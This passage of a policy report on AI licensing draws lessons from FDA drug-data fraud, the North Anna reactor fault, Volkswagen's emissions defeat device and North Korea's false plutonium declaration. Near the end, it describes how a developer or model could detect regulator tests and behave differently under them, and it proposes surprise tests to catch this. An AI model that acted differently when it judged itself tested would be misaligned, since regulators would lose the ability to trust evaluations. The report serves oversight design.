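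The FDA had learned not to rely on such reviews alone. A consultant reviewed applications for American Therapeutics, one of the first companies implicated in the scandal. FDA staff then checked four of those reviews and in each one found false information or discrepancies that the consultant had missed. Paul Vogel, who ran the agency's compliance work on generic drugs, warned that an audit of falsified records may only confirm that "false records corroborate each other". He urged Par to interview the employees named in its records, but some refused to discuss the records. An audit of an AI developer would have the same weakness if the auditor read only test reports and never spoke to the engineers or examined the computing logs.

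The company's chief executive signs a commitment to a written corrective plan to prevent further wrongdoing. The plan covers procedures, training, discipline and an ethics programme, and it names a senior manager responsible for carrying it out.

When an application is fraudulent, the FDA normally refuses or withdraws approval instead of letting the company send better data. The company must then file a new application that identifies the false parts of the old one. The agency may also ask it to recall and retest products already on sale. The same approach to corrections would suit AI licences, because a developer that could simply replace a false compute figure with the true one would lose little by trying the false one first.

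FDA inspectors return to confirm that the company has completed the internal review and carried out the plan. The agency then resumes review of all the affected applications together, so a company cannot fix the application for its most profitable product and neglect the rest.

The FDA can make exceptions for a product that is medically necessary, could be a significant breakthrough or has no adequate alternative supplier. In 1991, it gave AIDS drugs as an example of products whose review might continue while investigators checked the data.

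### Why the distrust spreads to other applications

Companies objected that the FDA should not hold up applications in which it had found nothing wrong. One commenter said the policy amounted to debarment. The agency replied that, in its experience, every company that had given FDA staff illegal gratuities had also submitted fraudulent data. When it found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it usually found them in others from the same company.

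One false application is strong evidence that a company's other applications may be false too. Suppose that 10 of 100 companies falsify half their applications, the other 90 falsify none, and all of them file the same number. An application picked at random has a 5 percent chance of being false. But if the authority catches a company in one falsehood, that company must be among the ten, and each of its other applications has about a 50 percent chance of being false. Real companies do not divide so neatly, but a reviewer who ignored the first falsehood would still badly underestimate the risk in the rest.

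The inference is weaker if one person was responsible and could have affected only a few files. The FDA says it may then limit its assessment to those files. When false data came from an outside laboratory, the FDA considers whether the applicant knew or should have known, and whether the same laboratory supplied data for other applications. An AI authority could make similar distinctions. A false chip count from one data centre might give it reason to doubt every run there. If the chief executive lied about test results, it would have reason to doubt everything the company had filed.

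Deferral is also a powerful deterrent. In the earlier example, a false forecast gave a developer a six-month head start worth $500 million, or about $83 million a month. Suppose that each month of delay to its next model costs it the same amount, and that the authority has a 40 percent chance of discovering that the forecast was false. Under a policy like the FDA's, the authority would not have to prove that the company knew. A one-year deferral would then have an expected cost of $400 million, and an 18-month deferral $600 million. The expected cost of any deferral longer than 15 months would exceed the gain from the false forecast. This works only if the developer needs another licence, so it would do little to deter a company that expects to sell itself after one successful model.

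### Debarment under the 1992 act

The policy delays applications, but it does not ban anyone from applying. When the FDA published it, the agency had no express power to impose such a ban, known as debarment. Congress granted that power in the Generic Drug Enforcement Act, which became law on 13 May 1992. The House had passed the bill 413 to 0.

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *FDA's Faulty Safeguards Against Corruption* (2008), a report by the committee's Republican staff, explains the rules. They treat companies and individuals differently:

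| | Companies | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction that requires debarment | Federal felony related to developing or winning approval for a generic drug | Federal felony related to developing or winning approval for any drug |
| Length | One to ten years; permanent for a second case within ten years | Permanent |
| Effect | No submitting generic drug applications or helping with them | No work in any capacity for a company with a drug application |

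The FDA may also debar companies and individuals for up to five years over lesser offences. It can do this to some people who have no conviction, including a senior manager who knew of the crime, knew it was illegal and failed to act. Where debarment is mandatory, the agency must start the case within five years of the conviction.

A company that falsifies data about a new brand-name drug does not face corporate debarment. According to Pink Sheet, Congressman Henry Waxman had argued that sanctions should cover anyone who does business with the FDA, while Dingell thought the breadth of the generic scandal called for "unique" remedies. The law followed Dingell's view in its treatment of companies. An AI law written after a scandal could easily repeat this mistake by covering only the kind of model or developer that caused the scandal.

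The FDA's *Debarment List* (2004) starts with Charles Chang, whom the agency debarred permanently in March 1993. Jacob Rivers, a Bolar executive who had taken part in the Dyazide switch, followed in April. By February 2008, the FDA had debarred 71 individuals, 32 of them from the generic drug scandal, but no companies. In cases since 2000, it had taken more than 38 months on average to begin a debarment, while the Federal Communications Commission took about eight months to complete one. The House staff also listed 40 people convicted over a three-year period whom they thought the FDA could and should have debarred.

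The FDA still lists no company as debarred over drug applications, and its list of expired debarments includes none either.

### Ranbaxy

The main later test of these powers was the case of Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian company that sold generic drugs in the United States. Much of the evidence concerned stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps its quality. A manufacturer stores samples in a chamber at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, such as after three, six and nine months. The results support the expiry date on the packet.

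Ranbaxy ran some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. It also ran tests on the same day or within a few days of each other when they should have been months apart. Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) adds that the company kept samples awaiting testing in a refrigerator at four degrees Celsius without telling the FDA. Most drugs deteriorate more slowly in the cold, so refrigeration could make a product look more durable than it was. In some applications, Ranbaxy submitted data for samples that did not exist, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*.

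In 2003 and 2005, outside consultants warned Ranbaxy about manufacturing and testing problems. FDA inspectors found incomplete test records at its plants in Paonta Sahib and Dewas in early 2006. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy director who had overseen a project on the company's internal data, filed a whistleblower lawsuit in April 2007. In September 2008, the FDA barred imports of 30 generic drugs from Ranbaxy plants.

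On 25 February 2009, the FDA (2009) invoked the Application Integrity Policy against Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant. It stopped reviewing applications that contained data from the plant, including applications for some drugs that Ranbaxy made in the United States. Applications without data from the plant could continue. The FDA said it had no evidence that the drugs on sale failed their quality specifications, and it advised patients to keep taking them.

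In January 2012, Ranbaxy agreed to a consent decree, a court order that required it to hire outside experts to audit the affected applications, withdraw those that contained false data and set up an office of data reliability. By August, the FDA had withdrawn 27 applications at the company's request, as Gaffney (2012) reported in *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations*. Ranbaxy also gave up any right it had to 180 days of exclusive sales on three pending generics, a head start that US law grants in some cases to the first generic applicant.

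On 13 May 2013, its American subsidiary, Ranbaxy USA, pleaded guilty to seven felonies. One concerned adulterated drugs, two concerned reports it failed to file on time, and four concerned false statements to the FDA. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, one of the late reports concerned a batch of the acne drug Sotret. The company knew in January 2003 that the batch had failed a test, but kept distributing it in the United States for another 13 months.

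The $500 million settlement consisted of $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million for civil claims. Ranbaxy and the government agreed that the company had gained $100 million from the crimes. A company that expected only the criminal penalties would profit on average from such conduct unless the chance of punishment exceeded 67 percent. With the full $500 million, the break-even chance falls to 20 percent. The 20 percent figure is too low, because the civil claims covered a longer period and presumably a larger gain.

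Skadden's lawyers thought the felony pleas made debarment mandatory, yet Ranbaxy never appeared on the debarment list. The wording of the act may explain this. It covers crimes related to developing a generic drug or winning approval for it, and the House staff found that the FDA did not debar for crimes committed after approval. The charges against Ranbaxy USA concerned drugs already on the market and annual reports about them. If that is the reason, a company can lie to its regulator for years after approval without risking debarment. An AI licensing law should cover false statements at any stage, including progress reports during training. It should also extend debarment to the parent company, or a developer could let one subsidiary plead guilty and apply through another.

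The FDA took further action against Ranbaxy plants in Mohali and Toansa in 2013 and 2014. Sun Pharmaceutical completed its takeover of Ranbaxy in March 2015, according to the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*. The Paonta Sahib plant is still on the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List*, more than 17 years after the agency added it.

### Criticisms and replies

The list now has 11 companies, five of which the FDA marks as out of business. Two, Superpharm and Biopharmaceutics, date from the generic drug scandal. The agency last added a company in October 2011. So few cases could mean that the policy deters fraud, or that the FDA has stopped using it. The FDA can also keep a company's products off the market through import bans and consent decrees. *What You Don't Know about AIP Can Hurt You* (Gibbs, 2005), by a lawyer for medical device companies, describes unpublished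 "integrity holds" on individual applications, which the FDA's device centre reportedly used often. Such holds can hardly deter applicants who never hear about them, so an AI authority should at least publish how many it imposes.

Gibbs's main complaint was that the policy was unfair. The FDA could list a company under vague criteria, without warning or a hearing, and keep it listed for conduct the company had already corrected. He also doubted whether the law allowed the agency to stop reviewing sound applications because of an unrelated false one. The FDA had argued in 1991 that deferral was not a penalty, because it could still approve the applications later, and that it would ordinarily notify applicants of wrongdoing. The first argument is weak, because a deferral of several years can ruin a company. An AI licensing law should expressly give the authority the power to defer applications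 in this way, and let the developer answer the evidence within a few weeks while the review stays on hold.

Release from the list is slow. Swit (2017), formerly Par's general counsel, said in *The Application Integrity Program (AIP)* that only a handful of companies had survived listing, typically after at least four years. The FDA's record is more varied: Diagnostic Products Corporation left the list after 18 months, Applied Biotech after about five years and Hill Dermaceuticals after ten. A frontier AI developer would probably not survive a ten-year deferral. The licensing authority could commit to inspecting within, say, 60 days of receiving a completed corrective plan, so that the length of the delay would depend mainly on the developer.

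Detection was slow too, and much of it began outside the FDA. A competitor exposed the gratuities, and a laboratory knew about Bolar seven years before the scandal broke. At Ranbaxy, consultants warned of problems at least two years before the 2006 inspections. Dingell conceded that a routine inspection would probably not have uncovered Par's sample switch, but the special inspections of 1989 produced results once investigators knew what to look for. An AI authority would need a way for rivals, evaluators and staff to report suspicions, and enough inspectors to follow them up.

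The FDA has also been criticised for doing too little after it finds false data. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* examined its response to fraud at Cetero, a laboratory that tested drugs for many manufacturers. The FDA withdrew none of the drugs, while its European counterpart withdrew seven. The FDA told manufacturers to repeat, reanalyse or audit many of the tests, but it moved slowly and told the public almost nothing. If an evaluator used by several AI developers had invented results, the licensing authority would need to know at once which licences depended on them.

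More recently, the FDA has acted against individuals over falsified studies. PolicyRisk's *FDA Bans Drug Felon Bernardo Garmendia for Life from Industry* reports that the agency permanently debarred Garmendia on 14 March 2025. A court had convicted him in June 2023 of conspiracy to commit wire fraud in connection with a clinical trial. The debarment came about 21 months after the conviction, a shorter gap than the average in the House report.

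Withdrawing drugs can also hurt the people who need them. The judge who sentenced Perkal said that patients were having to "spend exorbitant amounts of money" on brand-name drugs because so many generics had left the market, according to Pink Sheet's *Former PharmaKinetics Exec Perkal Sentenced to Four Months Home Detention*. The FDA's exceptions for essential medicines are reasonable, since a patient may be worse off with no drug than with one whose paperwork is in doubt. Similar exceptions would be riskier in AI licensing, because a government that depends on one developer for defence or cyber security could declare every model essential, and the developer would then have little reason to tell the truth. A licensing law that allows such exceptions should let the authority review essential models first but require it to finish checking the data before granting a licence.

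## Omissions from technical approvals: the North Anna reactors and Volkswagen's diesel cars

The generic drug makers deceived the FDA mostly by sending it false data. Other applicants have won technical approvals by leaving out one decisive fact. A Virginia electricity company failed to report a geological fault under its planned nuclear reactors, and Volkswagen failed to report software that weakened its cars' pollution controls outside the official test. Regulators accepted that the Virginia company had not meant to deceive them, whereas Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose.

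### The fault under the reactors

Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) planned four reactors at North Anna, in rural Louisa County. It evaluated the site in 1968, and in 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission gave it permits to build the first two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor licensing in 1975.

A fault is a fracture in rock whose two sides have slipped past each other. If it slipped again under a reactor, it could damage the foundations or cooling pipes. An applicant therefore had to report any fault so that the agency's own geologists could assess it.

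- February 1970: a local geology professor told VEPCO's resident engineer that serious faulting was evident at the site. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), the engineer did not appreciate what this meant and did not tell his superiors.
- 30 April 1973: VEPCO filed a safety report stating that "faulting of rock at this site is neither known nor is it suspected". It had begun its own study of the fault about a week earlier.
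- 14 May 1973: geologists meeting about the site concluded that the fracture was a fault. VEPCO was seeking permits for the third and fourth reactors that month.
- August 1973: the North Anna Environmental Coalition, a citizens' group, asked the agency to reopen the case.

The fault turned out to be harmless. Under the agency's rules, a fault was "capable", and so a potential danger, if it had moved near the surface in the past 35,000 years or repeatedly in the past 500,000, if instruments had linked earthquakes to it, or if it was connected to another capable fault. According to the federal appeals court opinion in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Van Pelt, 1976), the fault ran up through 80 to 100 feet of saprolite, a soft, crumbly material that forms as rock weathers in place. Any slip would have disturbed the saprolite, which was intact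 and more than 500,000 years old. Minerals in cracks that cut across the fault suggested to geologists that it had not moved for at least 200 million years.

### Why silence counted as a false statement

Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC revoke a licence for "any material false statement" in the application. VEPCO's written denial of faulting was plainly a statement. But VEPCO had also failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at permit hearings and had not handed over its consultants' geological reports, and these omissions were not statements in the ordinary sense of the word.

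The Commission, the NRC's governing body, ruled in 1976 that the phrase "material false statement" covered silence on matters of major importance to a licensing decision. It reasoned that the agency can't decide whether a reactor will protect the public without full information from the applicant. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, upheld this reading in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). The rule therefore covers pure omissions, which Rule 10b-5 in securities law does not.

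The NRC did not have to prove that VEPCO knew its statements were false, and everyone in the case agreed that VEPCO had believed them. The licensing board that first heard the charges conceded that a penalty can't deter an innocent mistake, but thought it could deter ignorance by making companies try harder to collect the facts. For the same reason, the board attributed the resident engineer's knowledge to the company. Otherwise, a company could have protected itself by keeping bad news from leaving the construction site.

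The Commission asked whether a reasonable member of its staff should consider the information in doing their job. The fault under the reactor obviously met that test, even though it was harmless. The Commission did not have to show that anyone had relied on the false statement or would have decided differently.

The Commission cleared VEPCO on two charges that concerned a consultant's opinion, because the consultant sincerely held the opinion and had investigated with reasonable care. The Fourth Circuit pointed out that the Commission had not excused insincere opinions, or false statements of fact disguised as opinions. Under this approach, much as under *Omnicare*, an AI developer's honest and well-researched capability forecast would be safe even if it proved wrong.

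A Justice Department memo of May 1977 casts doubt on what the parties had agreed about VEPCO's beliefs. In it, Bradford Whitman found that VEPCO had a "consistent policy" of not filing any formal document that would have disclosed the fault to the licensing board and the public, according to Claims Journal's *Va. Nuclear Plant Owner Knew of Faulting* (2011). POGO, a watchdog group, summarised the memo in a letter to the NRC. When geologists confirmed the fault in May 1973, VEPCO's president told his staff to inform the regulators by telephone so that the news would not leak to the public. The agency's own staff had verified the fault by June but did not promptly tell the licensing board.

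Whitman recommended against prosecution because VEPCO could have called much of the agency's regulatory staff to testify that they had known about the fault. The coalition asked the Fourth Circuit to consider the memo, but the court refused because the NRC had not had the memo when it decided the case. The court then cited VEPCO's lack of intent as a reason to uphold a mild penalty. The civil case succeeded because it did not depend on what VEPCO's managers believed, though the NRC might have imposed a larger fine if it had investigated their beliefs.

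### A power to revoke that the NRC rarely used

Section 186 lets the NRC revoke a licence for a false statement, but also if it learns of conditions that would have justified refusing the original application, or if the holder breaks one of its regulations. The section says a licence "may" be revoked, which leaves the decision to the agency. A letter to the NRC's chairman, *In the Matter of Virginia Electric and Power Company*, quoted enforcement criteria of December 1974 under which the agency would "ordinarily" revoke a licence over any material false statement in the application.

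In the North Anna case, the licensing board found 12 false statements and fined VEPCO the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $60,000 in total. It left the permits in place, reasoning that the geological fault was inactive, the public would need the electricity, and nobody had shown a deliberate plan to deceive. The Commission later reduced the count to seven statements and the fine to $32,500.

Environmental Law Reporter thought the board's real reason was the $600 million that VEPCO had already invested in the site. At 8 percent, interest on $600 million is about $130,000 a day, so the final fine equalled about six hours of interest. The coalition had asked for $705,000, which was less than six days' worth. The journal favoured a temporary suspension, which would have cost VEPCO far more than any fine the board could impose. VEPCO planned to pass the fine on to its customers until the board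 forbade it.

The NRC was just as reluctant to revoke licences in later cases. Zech (1986), a letter from the NRC's chairman to a congressman, lists 25 cases in which the agency had acted over material false statements. It revoked a licence in only one, that of a testing laboratory whose manager had wilfully lied to an inspector. The NRC also refused the coalition's request to revoke North Anna's operating licences over further alleged falsehoods (NRC, 1979).

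An AI authority would feel the same pressure once a developer had spent a billion dollars on a training run. Revocation would be easier if the law required the authority to disregard money the developer spent after making a false statement. Otherwise, a developer could protect its licence by spending quickly.

### The duty to be complete and to volunteer bad news

By the mid-1980s, the NRC was using the term "material false statement" for both lies and innocent mistakes. Most people took it as an accusation of lying, and the agency worried that companies would withhold information for fear of the label. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), a memo from the NRC's secretary, records the Commission's approval of a new rule and its reasons. Some commenters wanted to keep the label for all errors because the stigma encouraged companies to report fully. The Commission answered that the label would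 be more effective if reserved for egregious cases involving knowledge or careless disregard.

The new rule, the NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), contains two duties:

- Information that an applicant or licence holder gives the NRC, and the records it has to keep, must be "complete and accurate in all material respects".
- If it identifies information with a significant implication for public health and safety or national security, it must notify the NRC within two working days, unless another rule already requires a report.

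Breaching either duty does not require an intent to deceive. The NRC can still impose its full range of penalties, including revocation, because section 186 allows it to revoke a licence for breaking a regulation. Intent now mainly affects how severe a violation is.

Companies complained that "significant" was vague and that cautious companies would send the NRC too many reports. The NRC replied that companies did not have to guess what officials would find important. A company breaks the notification rule only if it recognised that information was significant and did not report it, and the NRC can look for objective signs that the company recognised this.

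This answer makes the duty fairer but weaker. If the rule had applied at North Anna in 1970, the resident engineer's silence would probably not have broken the duty to notify, because he did not see the significance of what the professor told him. But VEPCO's written denial of faulting in 1973 would have broken the duty to be accurate, whatever the company believed.

The rule also does not cover manufacturers of reactor components, which send the NRC technical reports that many later licence applications rely on. ExchangeMonitor's *RadWaste Monitor Vol. 12 No. 40* reports that the NRC declined to extend the duty to these companies, and that the petitioner, Lieberman, complained that they would be held responsible only for deliberate errors. An AI authority would rely on cloud companies, chip makers and outside evaluators in the same way, so a similar duty should apply to anyone who submits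 technical evidence.

The NRC is rewriting its regulations under a May 2025 executive order. The duty appears again in its newer Part 53 rules, under *§ 53.070 Completeness and accuracy of information* (eCFR, as of June 2026).

### Volkswagen's hidden software

In the United States, a carmaker can't sell a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a certificate of conformity, which confirms that cars built as described in the application meet the emissions limits. The carmaker runs most of the tests itself and submits the results.

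The application must also list every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any part or software that changes how the pollution controls work in response to something it senses, such as temperature or speed. Many are legitimate, such as those that protect a cold engine from damage. If a device makes the controls less effective, the carmaker must justify it and explain why it is not a defeat device, which is one that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason.

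In the standard laboratory test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's list omitted software that detected this test. The software compared signals such as speed, running time and air pressure with the published pattern, and later versions also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which barely moves on rollers. When the signals matched, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road, the software turned them down, and the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and irritate the lungs.

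Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired them in 2013 to measure diesel emissions on American roads because it hoped to show European regulators how clean the cars were. The researchers fitted a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 with portable equipment that sampled the exhaust. They drove all three on city, motorway and hill routes in California, and took the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

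The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams a mile. On the road, the Jetta emitted about 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and the Passat about 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed within the limit except on a steep rural climb, so a diesel car could comply in ordinary driving. Both Volkswagens passed on rollers in a Californian state laboratory.

When regulators asked about the gap, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled about 500,000 cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's regulators then varied the official test by repeating one part of it, and emissions rose as the test went on. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after California and the EPA made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Employees kept deleting files even then, as the company's general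 counsel acknowledged in court (Los Angeles Times, 2017).

### Fines and prison sentences

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. The case covered about 590,000 cars, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, and had to accept an independent monitor. It had already agreed to a $15 billion settlement with environmental authorities and car owners. Together, these sums come to about $33,000 per car, which is more than many of the cars cost new.

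The Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* sets the maximum criminal fine at twice the gross gain or twice the gross loss, whichever is greater. A fine of twice the gain removes the profit from cheating only if the chance of punishment is at least 50 percent. The loss-based maximum applies when the harm to others exceeds the company's gain, as it might with an unsafe AI model.

The Justice Department reported that IAV, an engineering firm that helped design and test the software, agreed to pay $35 million. Contractors that knowingly help an AI developer rig a test should face similar liability.

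American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017. James Liang, an engineer who had worked on the software, got 40 months after cooperating with prosecutors. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan and misled regulators about the road tests, got seven years. Most of the other people charged were in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

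In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud after a trial of nearly four years. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and the former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months. The other two, including a former member of the Volkswagen brand's management board, received suspended sentences.

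More than 11 years after Volkswagen's admission, the German cases are still going on. The fourth fraud trial did not start on 2 November 2026 as planned, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert* (2026). Three weeks later, Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselaffäre* (2026) reported that the fifth and last of the larger trials was about to begin. Responsibility for the scandal remains unsettled, according to Brahmann's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026).

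### Intent, detection and the size of the penalty

| | North Anna | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted fact | A fault under the reactors | Software that weakened pollution controls on the road |
| Intent | None, by agreement of the parties; later disputed | Admitted |
| Who brought it into the open | A citizens' group and local newspapers | University researchers, then regulators |
| Time undetected | About three and a half years after the 1970 warning | About seven years of sales |
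| Actual harm | None from the fault | Excess pollution from about 590,000 cars |
| Penalty for the company | $32,500 | $4.3 billion, plus a $15 billion settlement |
| Prison | None | Yes, in the United States and Germany |

Volkswagen's criminal penalty alone was about 86,000 times VEPCO's fine. Intent explains only part of that gap, because Volkswagen also did much more harm and was prosecuted under a different law. A better comparison is another NRC case, in which the company that ran the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio admitted that the government could prove its employees knowingly made false representations to the agency. The company agreed to pay $28 million, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). Adjusted for inflation, that is more than 200 times VEPCO's fine.

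At North Anna, any geologist who looked into the excavation could see the fault, and several people knew about it, but the information did not reach the board that decided on the permits. A duty to volunteer it would have helped. Volkswagen already had a duty to list its software and ignored it. Regulators could catch the company only by testing the cars in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test.

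### A duty to volunteer facts about a model

No AI licensing law yet contains a rule like section 50.9, so the effect of such a rule on developers can only be inferred. The earlier applicant that kept quiet about a model's escape would probably have filed an incomplete application, since the escape could influence the authority's view of the applicant's safeguards. The developer that doubled its training run in May would have had two working days to report the change, if it recognised that the larger run had serious safety implications.

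The law could avoid arguments about what a developer recognised by listing events that always count as significant: an escape, a theft of weights, a large increase in planned compute, or a test score above a level that requires stronger safeguards. A general duty to disclose would cover other significant events. The authority should also treat what an engineer knows as known to the company, as the board did with VEPCO.

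The telephone calls at North Anna suggest that a developer should also have to report problems in writing to the officials who decide on its licence, and that the authority should keep a dated record of these reports. A developer could not then defend itself by saying it had mentioned a problem to a friendly contact on the staff. The record would also show whether the staff had held the information back.

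### Tests that an applicant cannot predict

An AI developer could copy Volkswagen's method fairly easily. It could recognise the authority's accounts and, for them alone, use a weaker model, give the model less computing time, or switch on extra filters. The licence form should therefore require a list, equivalent to the EPA's list of auxiliary devices, of everything that changes a model's behaviour according to who is using it or how, with a reason for each item. Many entries would be innocent, such as stricter filters for children, but leaving one out would be a false declaration.

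Since a developer that cheats would omit its switch from the list, the authority would also have to test without warning. It could record a fingerprint of the weights, then choose problems at random, submit them through ordinary customer accounts, and compare the results with the official ones. If the tests are independent and the developer's software recognises 90 percent of them, it would recognise every test in a set of ten about 35 percent of the time, but every test in a set of thirty only about 4 percent of the time.

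Small changes to a known test can also help, as they did in California. If a model fails the official hacking problems but solves similar ones with different file names and wording, something about the official version is affecting the result. Hidden tests would also be useful against models that suspect on their own that they are being tested.

The authority would find such a discrepancy much harder to interpret than the EPA did. The EPA could measure a car's nitrogen oxides in a standard unit and compare them with a legal limit. Different roads and driving styles could explain emissions somewhat above that limit, but hardly 35 times the limit. A model's dangerous capabilities have no natural unit, and its score on a test depends on how well the testers elicit them. If outside testers get 60 percent where the developer reported 40, the developer may have lied, or the testers may have written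 better instructions.

The authority could narrow this gap by specifying the conditions of each test and the score that triggers stronger safeguards. The NRC's definition of a capable fault similarly set a cut-off of 35,000 years, which was somewhat arbitrary, but geologists could measure against it and settle the question. However, they were examining rock that had been there for millions of years, whereas a developer can change its model between tests.

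## False declarations by states: North Korea's plutonium and Syria's chemical weapons

American regulators could fine Volkswagen once they had caught it, and courts could jail its staff. No comparable authority can punish a government for a false declaration. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons nevertheless depend on governments' declarations, as a treaty on frontier AI probably would.

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any. Each declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare the declaration with what they count and measure. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In both systems, inspectors test whether a declaration is correct and complete, but governments decide whether a state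 has broken the treaty, through the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors or the OPCW's Executive Council and its conference of all member states. Either organisation can take a case to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

Most discrepancies in states' declarations are innocent. In April 1993, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that states often make mistakes in their reports and that closer investigation normally clears them up (IAEA, 1993). He was there to explain why investigation had not cleared up the discrepancies in North Korea's report.

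### Measuring North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. In its initial report of 4 May, it declared about 90 grams of plutonium. It said it had separated the plutonium in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms, so North Korea had declared about 1 percent of what a weapon would need.

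To obtain plutonium, a plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, which leaves radioactive waste. The inspectors measured the isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic weights) in samples of the plutonium and the waste. The longer fuel spends in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it builds up relative to plutonium-239, so the ratio indicates how long the fuel was irradiated. Plutonium and waste from the same operation should have matching ratios.

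In July 1992, the inspectors began to find that North Korea's declared plutonium and waste did not match. Blix compared them to "two gloves which don't match". The plutonium also did not fit the history that North Korea had given for the fuel, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The mismatch meant that there had to be both plutonium and waste that North Korea had not declared.

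A second isotope measurement can show when a plant separated plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. If *R* is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, then after *t* years

*R* ≈ 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

*R* is about 5 percent one year after separation, 10 percent after two years and 16 percent after three. If all the plutonium came from one operation in 1990, every sample should give the same date. The IAEA said its analyses suggested several operations. It gave the Security Council no dates, but later accounts put the separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

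These measurements could not establish how much plutonium was missing. Blix said it could be grams, enough for a laboratory experiment, or kilograms, possibly enough for a bomb. The amount of waste could settle the question, because separating a kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. The declared 90 grams would account for about 18 cubic metres, while enough plutonium for a bomb would leave about 1,600. Although a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, that much waste needs a proper storage site.

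North Korea had an innocent explanation. In May 1992 it told Blix that its scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium in an experiment in the 1970s. It later said, in a statement circulated by the United Nations (1995), that they had put solution from that experiment into the waste tank. The old solution could have altered the waste's isotopes, but it would not explain why the declared plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel it came from. Samples from other waste sites would have helped to test the explanation, but North Korea refused to allow them.

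### The refusal and what followed

The inspectors wanted to see two sites at Yongbyon. In September 1992, North Korea let IAEA officials into one, which looked like a one-storey military building. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which the officials had not seen because North Korea had since landscaped the ground around the building. Pictures of the other site showed workers covering what looked like a waste store with earth and planting trees on it. The pictures came from the United States, according to an account published by UN-Oceans.

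North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. The agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts, that it could not ignore other relevant information, and that calling a site military did not exempt it from inspection. It offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets. An AI inspectorate would hear the same objections about data centres on military bases, so its founding treaty should explicitly allow it to use intelligence and whistleblowers' reports.

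On 9 February 1993, Blix requested a special inspection, which the agreement allows when a state's information is inadequate. The agency had never before requested one for an undeclared site. North Korea complained that he had acted a day after his inspectors returned to Vienna, before they could redo their calculations. The Board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice.

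On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the agency could not verify that nuclear material had stayed out of weapons. The non-compliance finding rested on North Korea's refusal of access, so the Board did not have to prove that the initial report was a lie. A licensing body could similarly treat an applicant that blocks an inspection as in breach for that reason alone, and refuse the licence because it could not verify the application.

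The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, as WISE International noted. In spring 1994, North Korea unloaded the reactor without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history.

That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal postponed the inspections that might have resolved the 1992 discrepancy until the first reactor was well advanced, and construction never got that far. The agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its departure from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors never established how much plutonium it had separated before 1992.

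### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA was already suspicious of incomplete declarations when it began inspecting North Korea, because Iraq had embarrassed it a year earlier. Inspectors had regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, and found the declared material where it should be. But Iraq was also running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspection agreement covered all of Iraq's nuclear material, but inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared, at places agreed in advance.

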